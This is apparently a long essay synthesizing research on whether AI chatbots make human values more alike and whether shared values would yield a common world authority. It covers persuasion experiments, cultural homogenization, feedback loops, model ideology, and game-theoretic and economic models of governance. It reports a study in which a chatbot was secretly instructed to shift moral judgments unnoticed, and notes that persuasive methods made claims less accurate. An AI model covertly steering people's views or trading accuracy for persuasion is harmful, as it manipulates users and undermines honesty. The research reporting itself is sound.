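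People increasingly ask chatbots questions about health, money and everyday decisions that they used to ask someone they trusted. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and that politics is among the subjects they discuss.

A chatbot's tendencies matter more when a question has many good answers than when everyone should get the same one, as with the boiling point of water. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted 37,426 real English-language requests to GPT-4, an OpenAI model, and found that about 70 percent had many good answers.

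### Similar answers to open questions

Jiang and colleagues put 100 of these open questions to more than 70 models, 25 of which they describe in detail. They collected 50 answers to each question from every model, using settings meant to produce variety. To score how similar two answers were in meaning, they used software that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 for identical texts. In 79 percent of cases, a single model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8.

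Different models' responses were nearly as close to each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case. In the best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most of them compared it to a river.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time test with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. The original paper had described a second cluster of answers about weaving, but Schaeffer and colleagues instead found many smaller groups, including ones about sculptors, pickpockets, fires and glaciers. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried.

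Their stronger objection to the 0.8 threshold is that answers to one question share a subject and a format, so they score as similar even when their ideas differ. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. But neither team gave the same questions to people. If 750 people from one country each wrote a metaphor about time, river metaphors might dominate there too.

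Users can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made answers more diverse, and *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that the same model could reduce or increase the variety among student essays, depending on its instructions. Most people have little reason to ask, though, because the usual answers serve them well individually. *Technohybridism* (2026), a research survey, mentions an experiment in which ideas from AI raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike.

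### Suggestions that pull toward one culture

Similarity between models would matter more for global convergence if it drew people toward one culture. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each wrote short English texts about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others saw GPT-4o's suggestions for finishing their sentences. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

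With AI suggestions, the average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Indian writing moved toward unaided American writing more than American writing moved toward Indian writing. Texts also became more alike within each country.

A program trained to guess the writer's country was right 91 percent of the time when people wrote alone and 84 percent when they had AI suggestions. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 83 to 60 percent, not far above chance. The emails mention no food or festivals, so the suggestions must have changed something subtler than the choice of subject. Grammar correction does not explain the drop in accuracy either, since the suggestions reduced errors about equally in both groups.

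Some cultural detail also disappeared. One Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family. Another, who used AI, wrote about family gatherings and joyous celebrations in phrases that would fit almost any holiday.

There is much less evidence that anyone's preferences changed. Someone can accept a bland sentence about Diwali and still celebrate it as before. Of the Indians writing alone, 13 out of 24 chose an Indian public figure, compared with 16 out of 36 of those writing with AI. Three of those writing alone and five of those using AI chose Christmas. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues gave participants a values questionnaire only after the writing, to confirm that the two nationalities differed, which they did on eight of ten values.

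### Conversations that change opinions

Chatbots can change what people think about an issue as well as how they write. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 models. The conversations covered 707 political issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers told each model which side to argue, and participants rated their agreement with that side from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

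The most persuasive ordinary model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by almost 12 points compared with a control group. In one of the experiments, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

Much of the persuasion came from facts, or claims that sounded like facts. Models told to supply information shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Tailoring arguments to each listener added less than half a point on average.

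*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* has since compared AI with stronger human persuaders, including four world champion debaters, and found the AI more persuasive. If many people consult the same system, its owner could therefore have more influence over opinion than any human speaker. But the owner would have rivals. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained a small, freely available model to persuade, its effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching some far larger commercial models. Governments, parties and religious movements could all run models like this and pull people in different directions.

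Even a single persuader would not necessarily make people more alike. Suppose one person's agreement with a policy is 30 out of 100 and another's is 70. If a chatbot moves each of them up by 10 points, the gap between them is still 40. If each instead moves a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's position of 80, they end at 40 and 72, and the gap shrinks to 32. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the average shift toward whichever side they had assigned the chatbot to argue, so their results show that AI can move opinion, but not whether ordinary use brings opinions closer together.

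### Moral judgments and basic values

Teng and colleagues studied moral judgments, which people usually hold more firmly than views on policy. They asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had been secretly instructed to argue for leniency if they had rated the act above five and for strictness if they had rated it below five.

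Both kinds of argument shifted participants' ratings. When the chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and was 7.0 two weeks later. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that made neutral conversation, which suggests they had not noticed that it was trying to influence them.

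This chatbot pushed every judgment toward the middle of the scale, so here persuasion made judgments more alike. But the researchers chose that direction and could have had the chatbot push ratings toward the extremes instead. The ratings might also have moved closer together without the chatbot, because people who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time. Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out, but with so few participants the finding needs repeating.

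*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary use. It asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas in which personal interests conflicted with duties to others. After each of three dilemmas, participants completed a questionnaire on basic values such as achievement, tradition and concern for others. Before writing about the second dilemma, three-quarters of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told to help them think without recommending anything. The rest read a fixed set of AI-written considerations.

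All three chatbots shifted people's priorities toward personal interests by 0.3 to 0.4 points on a six-point scale, compared with the people who only read. The shift came mainly from a higher rating for personal success and power. It had almost disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI. It is also unclear how much of the shift came from talking to a machine, because the conversations took several minutes longer than the reading and the comparison group had also read AI-written text.

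Each chatbot gave different people very similar replies, with an average similarity close to 0.9, compared with about 0.5 for the participants' own messages. Even so, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people came to rank their values in the same order or that their advice became more alike. By the third dilemma, people who had used a chatbot differed less than the comparison group in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but they still favoured different values. As with acceptance of homosexuality in Canada and Hong Kong, people had moved in a common direction without converging.

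### When models and users learn from each other

A short experiment cannot capture effects that build up over years. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) warn of a loop in which models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from those people's opinions. Each repetition can look like new evidence, so a population may become very confident of something false.

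In the mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same quantity. Each person makes private observations and also hears the AI's estimate, which the AI forms from the people's beliefs. People treat the AI as an independent source, so they count their own earlier opinions twice when those opinions come back to them through the AI.

The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 means trusting the other as much as oneself. Each round trip between the people and the AI multiplies the weight of old opinions by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of people. If this product is 1 or less, new observations eventually outweigh old opinions and everyone approaches the truth. If it is greater than 1, the repeated opinions outweigh new observations and the group settles on a false answer. With 100 people, this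 happens when both weights are even slightly above 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.

For 900 million users, the same formula puts the threshold at weights of about 0.00003, so lock-in would seem almost unavoidable if the AI gave each person the same weight however many people it served. But Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to shrink as a group grows. If the AI averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ equals 1/(N − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ > 1, which means people must trust the AI more than themselves. Some already do on technical subjects, but probably fewer do on religion or politics. The model also leaves out conversation between people and anything the AI might learn from experiments or documents.

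Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents, each played by a small OpenAI model. The agents began with opinions taken from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarized what they all believed. On each of four topics, the agents' opinions converged near one extreme. The simulation shows how language models behave when they imitate people who defer to an authority, and real people may be more stubborn.

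The team analysed 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to the cheaper GPT-3.5. It also took a downward turn after each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. When the researchers followed the heaviest users individually, the main measure of variety fell after updates, but the drop could be due to chance.

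They call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. The measure also depends on which concepts people mention, not which side they take, so two users who argue opposite sides of the abortion debate in the same terms would count as similar.

AI can also change what people say to each other. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) simulates a social network in which 60 percent of users let an AI rewrite their posts. When the AI slightly favoured one side of the abortion debate, average opinion always drifted toward that side. The drift was largest when opinion was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the minority.

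These loops would affect culture somewhat as extra neighbours did in Axelrod's model, since a chatbot with a billion users is like a neighbour that every village shares. Diversity in the model fell as each village came into contact with more of the others.

### Which kinds of sameness researchers have measured

The studies of real users differ in what they measured, where and for how long:

| Study | What it measured | Participants | Period |
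|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Style and content of short texts | 118 people in India and the United States | One session |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinions on political issues | 76,977 people in the United Kingdom | Up to one month |
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgments of particular acts | 53 people in Hong Kong | Two weeks |
| Rahman and colleagues | Priorities among basic values | 200 people in the United States | Three tasks in a row |
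| Qiu and colleagues | Variety of concepts in users' messages | 167,062 users of one website | One year |

Only the Indian and American experiment compared countries, and it measured writing. Other studies found lasting changes in opinions and moral judgments, but the researchers had told the AI to push people in a particular direction. The study of basic values found a shift that had almost disappeared by the next task. The claim that AI is making the values of the world's peoples more alike is therefore still mostly an extrapolation from evidence about writing.

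The extrapolation may be right. A nudge that fades after one conversation could last if people have several conversations a day, and children who grow up with chatbots may be easier to influence than adults. The latest wave of the World Values Survey, which began in 2024, covers the first years of mass chatbot use. But if national averages have moved closer together, researchers will have to separate the influence of AI from that of war, inflation and other events.

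### Machines that look for agreement

Some researchers want AI to help people agree, and they tell the people using it that this is the goal. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group write their opinions on a political question. One language model drafts statements that the group might accept, and another predicts how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticize the best draft, and the system revises it.

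The research team tested the system in April and May 2023 with 5,734 residents of the United Kingdom, a sample that *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes as representative. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), more than 56 percent of participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's, and the AI's statements made room for dissenting opinions instead of simply siding with the majority. Tessler's team also reported that the process left groups less divided.

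People can agree to a statement without sharing values. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later paper on the Habermas Machine, defines common ground as whatever people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they do not believe it deeply. That might be enough to start a world authority, since the delegates who draft a constitution have to accept the text but can do so for different reasons. However, the British participants already shared a language, a parliament and a long habit of obeying the same laws, and a mediator between Indians and Pakistanis discussing Kashmir could not assume any of these.

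Critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* cites an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximize consensus may undermine free discussion, which should allow people to still disagree at the end. Many people may also refuse to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a later study in which people were less willing to join a discussion if AI ran it, especially those already sceptical of AI.

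Human attention is another limit, because a machine can summarize thousands of opinions but people still have to write and read them. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that each person send an AI representative to deliberate instead. This could make discussion among millions of people practical, but the AIs could also reach a consensus that the people they represent have never thought about.

### Do the models themselves agree?

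If AI systems come to share one set of values as they improve, even systems from competing companies could end up giving the world the same advice. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, found signs of this convergence. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then used each model's choices to calculate a numerical value for every outcome.

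More capable models had more similar valuations. On American policy questions, most models also clustered in one part of the political spectrum. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models converge because developers train large models on much of the same text. If so, the convergence reflects what people have written more than the models' own reasoning, and it only weakly supports the view that careful reasoning leads to one morality.

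Several researchers doubt that such tests reveal stable values. Khan (2025) argues in *Randomness, Not Representation* that survey-style measurements of a model's culture can depend on the test's design, and that a model that agrees with a culture on a few issues may not agree with it on others.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models similar choices within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, the broad order of preferences stayed the same, but finer rankings changed a lot.

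The most quoted results in *Utility Engineering* were exchange rates between lives. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the task typically altered such rates by a factor of about 2.5, enough to turn ten into four or twenty-five. The broad similarity between models may well hold despite this criticism, since the broad ordering did, but any precise statement of what the models agree on looks unreliable.

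Newer work finds both shared and separate values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that successive generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama models express an increasingly concentrated set of values. But the training that turns a raw model into an assistant shifts each model in a different direction, so models can become more consistent without becoming the same. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions across 54 runs. Three values appeared often enough in every model's instructions to count as universal, and helpfulness fell just short. Other values belonged to only some of the models.

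Agreement at this level is like the agreement among people who all favour health and wealth. Different models could then give the same advice about a vaccine but might still tell users different things about Taiwan.

### Models that reflect their makers

A model's answers to political questions depend on both where the model comes from and the user's language. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They first asked a model to describe someone, such as the American whistleblower Edward Snowden, then showed the description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because people look up politicians far more often than they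 ask a chatbot to rate its own ideology.

American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. Chinese models answering in Chinese gave more favorable ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so a single global product can give Arabic and Spanish speakers different answers.

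Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with equality and the environment, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty. In China, a Baidu model aimed at the home market favoured central planning more than an Alibaba model with more foreign users.

Buyl and colleagues tested models from 2024 and measured how they differ from one another, but did not compare those differences with the differences between people. A maker's nationality also doesn't explain all of a model's views. When Trhlik and colleagues asked which countries had cooler people or more interesting cultures, models from France, China and the United States all leaned toward poorer countries. Models can therefore share a style and many everyday preferences while disagreeing about the subjects that divide their makers' governments.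 For example, DeepSeek writes advertisements that sound like GPT-4o's, but it may describe a Hong Kong dissident differently.

Governments have reasons to keep AI models different from country to country. China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services for the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that encourages people to overthrow the state. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in mainland China, so most people there use systems that follow these rules. Russia's state-controlled bank Sberbank has built a model called GigaChat. The United Arab Emirates has Jais, and a German project produced Teuken to reflect European values better than models trained mainly on English. In the tests by Buyl and colleagues, Jais and Teuken were near opposite ends of the main political scale.

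Buyl and colleagues expect findings like theirs to encourage more governments to support home-grown models, and they see some merit in this because competition between viewpoints is healthy for democracy. But a national model protects diversity between countries more than within them. If one approved system advises everyone in a country, it may merge local opinions into a national one, as schools and national television did.

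### Personal assistants and chosen advisers

Personalization could preserve differences between individuals, because an assistant that remembers what its user cares about has less reason to give everyone the same advice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explores this in a simulation where each person has an assistant with its own record of that person's values. If the record updates slowly, the assistant can pull its user back toward their old opinions. Millions of such assistants would help keep people different but would also make it harder for anyone to change their mind. Qiu and colleagues similarly argue that personalization replaces one echo chamber for everybody with a small one for each user.

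People can also choose a model that already agrees with them, and Forethought expects many to do so when they seek moral advice. In the earlier example, one person's agreement with a policy was 30 and another's was 70, and a shared chatbot with a position of 80 reduced the gap between them from 40 points to 32. If the first person instead picks a chatbot at 20 and the second keeps the one at 80, and each again moves a fifth of the way toward their chatbot, they end at 28 and 72. The gap grows to 44, even though the chatbots are as persuasive as before.

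The effect of AI on the world's beliefs may therefore depend less on how persuasive the models become than on which models people use. A single model that everyone trusted would tend to make beliefs more alike, while a free choice between models could divide people within every country. If governments decide which models their citizens can use, opinions could grow more alike inside each bloc while the blocs move apart, much as values did in the European Union and its Russian-led rival.

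## Do shared values produce a shared decision-maker?

Even if schooling, reflection or AI eventually gave the world's peoples the same values, they would still have to turn those values into joint decisions that bind everyone. How hard that would be depends first on whose good the values refer to.

### The same value, different goals

Philosophers call a value agent-relative if it refers to its holder. An Indian and a Pakistani who both believe "my country should be safe" hold the same agent-relative value but want different things. "All people should be safe" is agent-neutral, because it describes the same outcome whoever holds it. This difference is easy to miss in survey results. For example, the World Values Survey asks whether people would be willing to fight for their country. If everyone on Earth said yes, the national averages would be identical, but the shared value could set any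 two countries against each other.

The consequences are easiest to see in a game in which two states, A and B, each decide whether to arm. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If A cares only about its own safety, it does better by arming, whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B disarms, and 2 instead of 1 if B arms. B reasons in the same way, so both arm and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both disarmed.

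Now suppose each state wants the highest total. If B disarms, the total is 6 when A disarms and 5 when A arms. If B arms, the total is 5 when A disarms and 4 when A arms. A disarms in either case, and by the same reasoning so does B.

Most people care about foreigners somewhat, but less than they care about their compatriots. Let w be the weight that A gives to B's payoff, where 1 means that A values it as much as its own. If B disarms, the outcome is worth 3 + 3w to A if A disarms and 4 + w if A arms. If B arms, the outcome is worth 1 + 4w to A if A disarms and 2 + 2w if A arms. Whatever B does, disarming is better for A only if w is greater than 1/2, meaning that A values B's payoff more than half as much as its own. That is a demanding standard when even most self-described world citizens want their leaders to put their own country's problems first.

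These payoffs also assume a fairly mild outcome for a state that disarms alone. If its armed neighbour could conquer it, its payoff might be −3 instead of 1. The total would then be 1 if only one state disarmed and 4 if both stayed armed, so even a completely impartial state would disarm only if it expected the other to disarm too. Two governments that both wanted the best for humanity could stay armed because neither was sure the other would disarm. They could also disagree about the facts. Each might believe, for example, that its own weapons kept the whole world safe.

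A treaty can lead selfish states to disarm if it changes the payoffs. Assadi describes a proposal by Jon Hovi and his collaborators that countries joining an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance and lose them if they break their promises. He thinks deposits could secure peace treaties in the same way. In the original game, losing a deposit worth 2 would cut the payoff for arming alone from 4 to 2, and the payoff when both arm from 2 to 0. Each state would then do better by disarming, whatever the other did.

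But someone has to hold the deposits and judge whether a state has cheated, so selfish states have a reason to create at least a small common authority. States that shared an agent-neutral goal and trusted each other would have less need for one.

### Is a group with one goal already an agent?

The best support for Bostrom's view that people with the same values already form an "agency" is Assadi's point that they would have no reason to leave the work to others. Assadi takes this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who studied why groups fail to provide things that would benefit all their members. They usually fail because each member bears the full burden of contributing but receives only part of the benefit. Olson mostly left philanthropic and religious organizations out of his theory because their members may count a benefit to anyone as a benefit to themselves.

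Religious organizations can share a creed without sharing a decision-maker. The Orthodox churches, for example, have no common head. In 2018, the Russian church broke off communion with the Patriarch of Constantinople because he had moved to recognize an independent church in Ukraine. They disagreed over who had authority in Ukraine, and their shared creed could not settle that question.

Even people with no such rivalry need some organization. Two relief agencies that both want to save as many lives as possible may send all their lorries to the same town because neither knows the other's plans. Either would gladly go elsewhere if someone told it to. This problem is much easier than the arms game, but shared values alone do not solve it.

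Forming a common judgment can be harder. Suppose three delegates to a world health council all want to prevent pandemics. They agree that the council should close a laboratory if its research is dangerous and there is no safer way to do it. They disagree about the facts:

| | Is the research dangerous? | Is there no safer way? | Should the council close the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
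| Delegate 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Delegate 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each delegate is consistent, but a majority accepts each of the two reasons for closing the laboratory and a majority also votes to keep it open. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it accepts every consistent set of individual opinions, counts everyone equally and decides every question by the same rule.

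The problem persists in a larger group. If 60 percent of a billion voters answer yes to each of the first two questions, and the two answers are unrelated, only 36 percent will say yes to both. The inconsistency disappears if, for instance, everyone who thinks there is no safer way also thinks the research is dangerous. A common authority may therefore depend on similar factual beliefs as well as similar values.

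Councils avoid the problem by giving some questions priority. They can vote on the two factual questions and let the decision follow from the answers, which would close this laboratory, or vote only on the decision, which would keep it open. Somebody has to choose between these methods, and that choice can determine the outcome. In later work, List and Pettit argue that a group can be a genuine agent if it organizes itself to keep its judgments consistent. On their view, Bostrom's like-minded humanity would not yet be an agent, but it might agree on a procedure more easily than a divided humanity would.

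### How many governments would be efficient?

People who can act together must still choose which decisions to make together. Economists treat this as a question about the best size for a country. Spolaore (2012), in *The Economics of Political Borders*, starts from public goods such as courts, defence and disease control. An extra citizen can usually benefit from these without leaving less for others, so they cost less per person in a larger country. If nothing else mattered, a single world government would be the most efficient arrangement.

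However, all citizens of a country have to live with the same laws, official languages and foreign policy. As a country expands, it usually takes in people who want different things from their government. *On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) introduced a model of the trade-off between the drawbacks of these differences and the savings from size.

A simple version places the world's people evenly along a line of length 1. Each person's position stands for both where they live and what they want from their government. Suppose N equal countries divide the line, each with its government in the middle. Each country is then 1/N long, and its citizens are on average a quarter of that length from their government, or 1/(4N).

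Let k be the cost of running one government, and let *a* be the cost to a person of being one unit of distance from their government. If the world's population counts as 1, the total cost is

kN + a/(4N).

The first term rises with the number of countries and the second falls. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which gives

N = ½√(a/k).

For example, if *k* is 1 and *a* is 400, the best number of countries is 10, with a total cost of 20. The total would be 25 with either 5 or 20 countries. With 5, people would spend less on government but live under policies they liked less, and with 20 the reverse would be true.

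The efficient number of countries varies with the square root of the cost of difference, so that cost has to fall a long way to change the number much. If the United Nations' 193 members are the efficient number today, halving the cost of difference would reduce the number only to about 136. Reducing the number to one would require the cost to fall by a factor of 193 squared, or about 37,000, if nothing else changed. (Countries come in whole numbers, so a fall by about half that factor would already make one government cheaper than two.) A rise in the cost of running a government would have the same effect as a fall in the cost of difference. New threats that made protection much more expensive could therefore favour larger countries even if people agreed no more than before.

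The figure of 37,000 depends heavily on the formula. Etro (2003), in *Globalization and Political Geography*, changes the model so that taxes do increasing damage as they rise. If each government spends a fixed amount, the efficient number of countries varies with the cube root of the cost of difference, and that cost would have to fall about 7 million-fold for a single country to be efficient. If governments also choose how much to spend, the number varies in direct proportion to the cost, so a 193-fold fall would be enough. All three versions imply that modest convergence would leave a world of many countries, but none gives a reliable estimate of how much convergence a world government needs.

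### What the formula leaves out

In a democracy, the people who like their government's policies least may vote to leave, even if a planner minimizing total costs would keep the country together. Someone at the edge of a country pays the same taxes as everyone else but is half its length from the government, twice the average distance. In the example where 10 countries would be efficient, people at the borders would prefer countries small enough for the world to hold about 14. Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democratization leads to secessions and that the world will generally have too many countries. Dictators can ignore people at the borders and tend to build states that are too large. A world authority that depended on consent would therefore face pressure to break up, which past empires could suppress.

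The rest of the country could pay dissatisfied regions to stay. Spolaore's example is the mainly German-speaking province of Bolzano in northern Italy, where separatists carried out attacks in the 1960s. Under a 1971 treaty with Austria, Italy agreed to give the province more autonomy, including over its finances, and to let the International Court of Justice settle disputes. Involving another state and an outside court made Italy's promise more credible. A single world decision-maker would have no other state or higher court to guarantee its promises to minorities.

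Redistribution between rich and poor regions could make a union less stable. Spolaore cites a model by Patrick Bolton and Gérard Roland in which regions disagree only because their incomes differ, and this difference is enough to break up a country. A rich region may leave to avoid paying for poorer ones. The problem would be severe for a world government, because income gaps between countries are far larger than those between the regions of most countries. Norwegians and Nigerians might share the same values and still disagree about a world income tax.

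War and trade also affect the size of countries. States have often united against a common enemy, and Ronald Reagan told the United Nations in 1987 that humanity's differences would quickly vanish if aliens threatened it. A world authority would have no such enemy, and peace would remove one of the main reasons for wanting a large state. Free trade also weakens the case for large states, because a small country is no longer limited to a small market. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2000) argue in *Economic integration and political disintegration* that even small cultural groups can now sustain a state of their own. The globalization that spreads a common culture may therefore also keep small countries viable.

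The simple model treats preferences as fixed, but governments can change them. According to Spolaore, the Ottoman Empire could tolerate very diverse subjects because it did not need their votes, while the more democratic states that followed used schools and propaganda to make their citizens alike. Shared values may be a result of common government as well as a cause of it. New divisions can also replace old ones. Religion once did much to determine borders in the Low Countries, but the difference between Dutch and French speakers later became more important.

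Finally, in the model, each country has one government that does everything. In practice, people can assign different tasks to different levels of government. Stopping a pandemic has large benefits of scale and most people want roughly the same result, while schools have smaller benefits of scale and parents want different things from them. The efficient number of authorities might be one for pandemics and thousands for schools. This favours a limited world authority like Wendt's, and it may explain why people in surveys prefer a world government restricted to global problems.

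A world authority might even treat its minorities better if its population were diverse. Opponents of the United States Constitution called a republic with such a large and varied population absurd. James Madison replied in 1787 that this size and variety would make it harder for a majority to impose its will on a minority. If he was right, people who still disagreed in a world where most had become very alike would have less protection, because they would face a more united majority.

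### The European Union

The European Union is the largest attempt so far to build a common authority over independent countries by agreement. Alesina, Tabellini and Trebbi (2017), in *Is Europe an Optimal Political Area?*, studied its 15 older members and Norway from 1980 to 2009. Over this period, the Union created a single market, a common citizenship and a shared currency. Poorer countries caught up with richer ones until the late 1990s, and after the euro began, national economies tended to rise and fall together more than before. But Europeans' values drifted slightly apart even as their countries built more common institutions.

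Institutions did not all converge either. The quality of courts and public administration in southern Europe fell further behind that of their northern counterparts. This could weaken a union even if its citizens had the same values, because people may agree with a common rule but not trust another country's officials to apply it.

Alesina and colleagues do not think cultural differences rule out a political union. They found about ten times as much diversity within the 16 countries as between them. If this is a ratio of variances, a measure of spread, merging all 16 would increase the variety of views a typical government faces by only about a tenth.

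The line model assumes almost the reverse. If people's preferences were spread evenly along a line and 16 equal countries divided it, the variance between countries would be 255 times as large as the variance within them. Borders in the model separate people who want different things from government, whereas in Western Europe most of the people who disagree about religion, gender roles or the economy already share a government. Because the 16 countries are fairly similar, a study of the whole world would probably find larger differences between countries, though not necessarily a pattern close to the model's.

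Europeans differ from each other no more than Americans do, and both groups have been growing apart. Alesina and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle to political union is probably national identity and language, which may greatly amplify small cultural differences. Americans share a language and a long history of nation-building. But their union also had to survive a civil war, which makes the comparison less encouraging for a peaceful route.

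If identity is the real obstacle, further convergence in values would do little to remove it. People may still be willing to share some decisions. In a poll that Alesina and colleagues cite from 2016, the year Britain voted to leave the European Union, 80 percent of Europeans wanted the Union to do more to fight terrorism, 77 percent to protect the environment and 71 percent to deal with migration from outside.

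The European Central Bank is already a shared decision-maker within a narrow field. It sets a single interest rate for 21 countries, even though French and German policymakers have long disagreed about how to manage an economy. The founding governments had to agree on a treaty and a mandate for the bank, but not on a common economic philosophy. Disagreement remains an obstacle to giving the European Union more power over taxes and spending, where such a narrow mandate would be harder to write.

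Since 2017, danger seems to have done more than shared values to extend the European Union's powers. In 2020, the pandemic led members to agree to borrow about €750 billion together, although several governments had previously opposed joint borrowing on that scale. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Union for the first time financed weapons for a country at war. In 2025, it created a €150 billion loan scheme for defence purchases. But its members kept their own armies and vetoes over most foreign policy. Hungary's government repeatedly used its veto to delay aid to Ukraine or win concessions.

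The European Union shows that independent states can create common institutions peacefully while their values diverge, so a world authority might need less convergence than its supporters suppose. But even after seventy years of integration among unusually similar countries, the Union cannot order a member's army to stand down.

### Do similar peoples fight less?

If shared values lead people toward a common authority, they should at least make war less likely. Spolaore and Wacziarg (2013), in *War and Relatedness*, found that closely related peoples were more likely to go to war with each other. They examined conflicts between more than 13,000 pairs of countries from 1816 to 2001, including many that fell short of war. They measured relatedness by differences in genes that natural selection does not affect, which build up over time and so indicate roughly how long ago two populations had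 common ancestors. They assume that related peoples tend to have similar preferences because they inherited habits and tastes from the same ancestors, but they do not claim that the genes they measured influence behaviour.

Of the 275 pairs of countries that fought a war with each other, more than half were in the most closely related quarter of all pairs. Only ten were in the most distant quarter. Seven of those ten involved South Africa, which the data classed by its mostly African population although a white government fought its wars.

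Related peoples usually live near each other, and neighbours have more opportunities to fight. Spolaore and Wacziarg therefore controlled for shared borders, distance, access to the same seas and colonial ties, among other factors. This greatly reduced the effect of relatedness but did not remove it. A typical increase in genetic distance (one standard deviation) still lowered a pair's chance of ever having been in conflict by 24 percent, from about 5.6 percent to 4.3 percent. The pattern also held within Europe, among countries outside Europe and in the years after the Cold War.

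Spolaore and Wacziarg argue that similar preferences cause conflict over things that only one side can have, but prevent it over things that everyone must share. If two people have a chicken sandwich and a ham sandwich and both prefer ham, they may fight over it, while people with different tastes can both be happy. But if they have to share a television, people with similar tastes will agree on a programme, while people with different tastes may fight over the remote control. Wars between states have mostly been over things that only one side can have, such as land, cities and natural resources. Spolaore and Wacziarg give the example of Jews and Arabs, who are closely related and both care deeply about Jerusalem.

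In one mathematical model, states fight only when both strongly want the same prize. When the losses from war are moderate, two states with identical tastes go to war over half of all prizes, and two with unrelated tastes over a quarter. The values in this model are agent-relative, meaning each state wants the prize for itself. For example, two governments that each want Jerusalem for their own people fight because they have the same preference.

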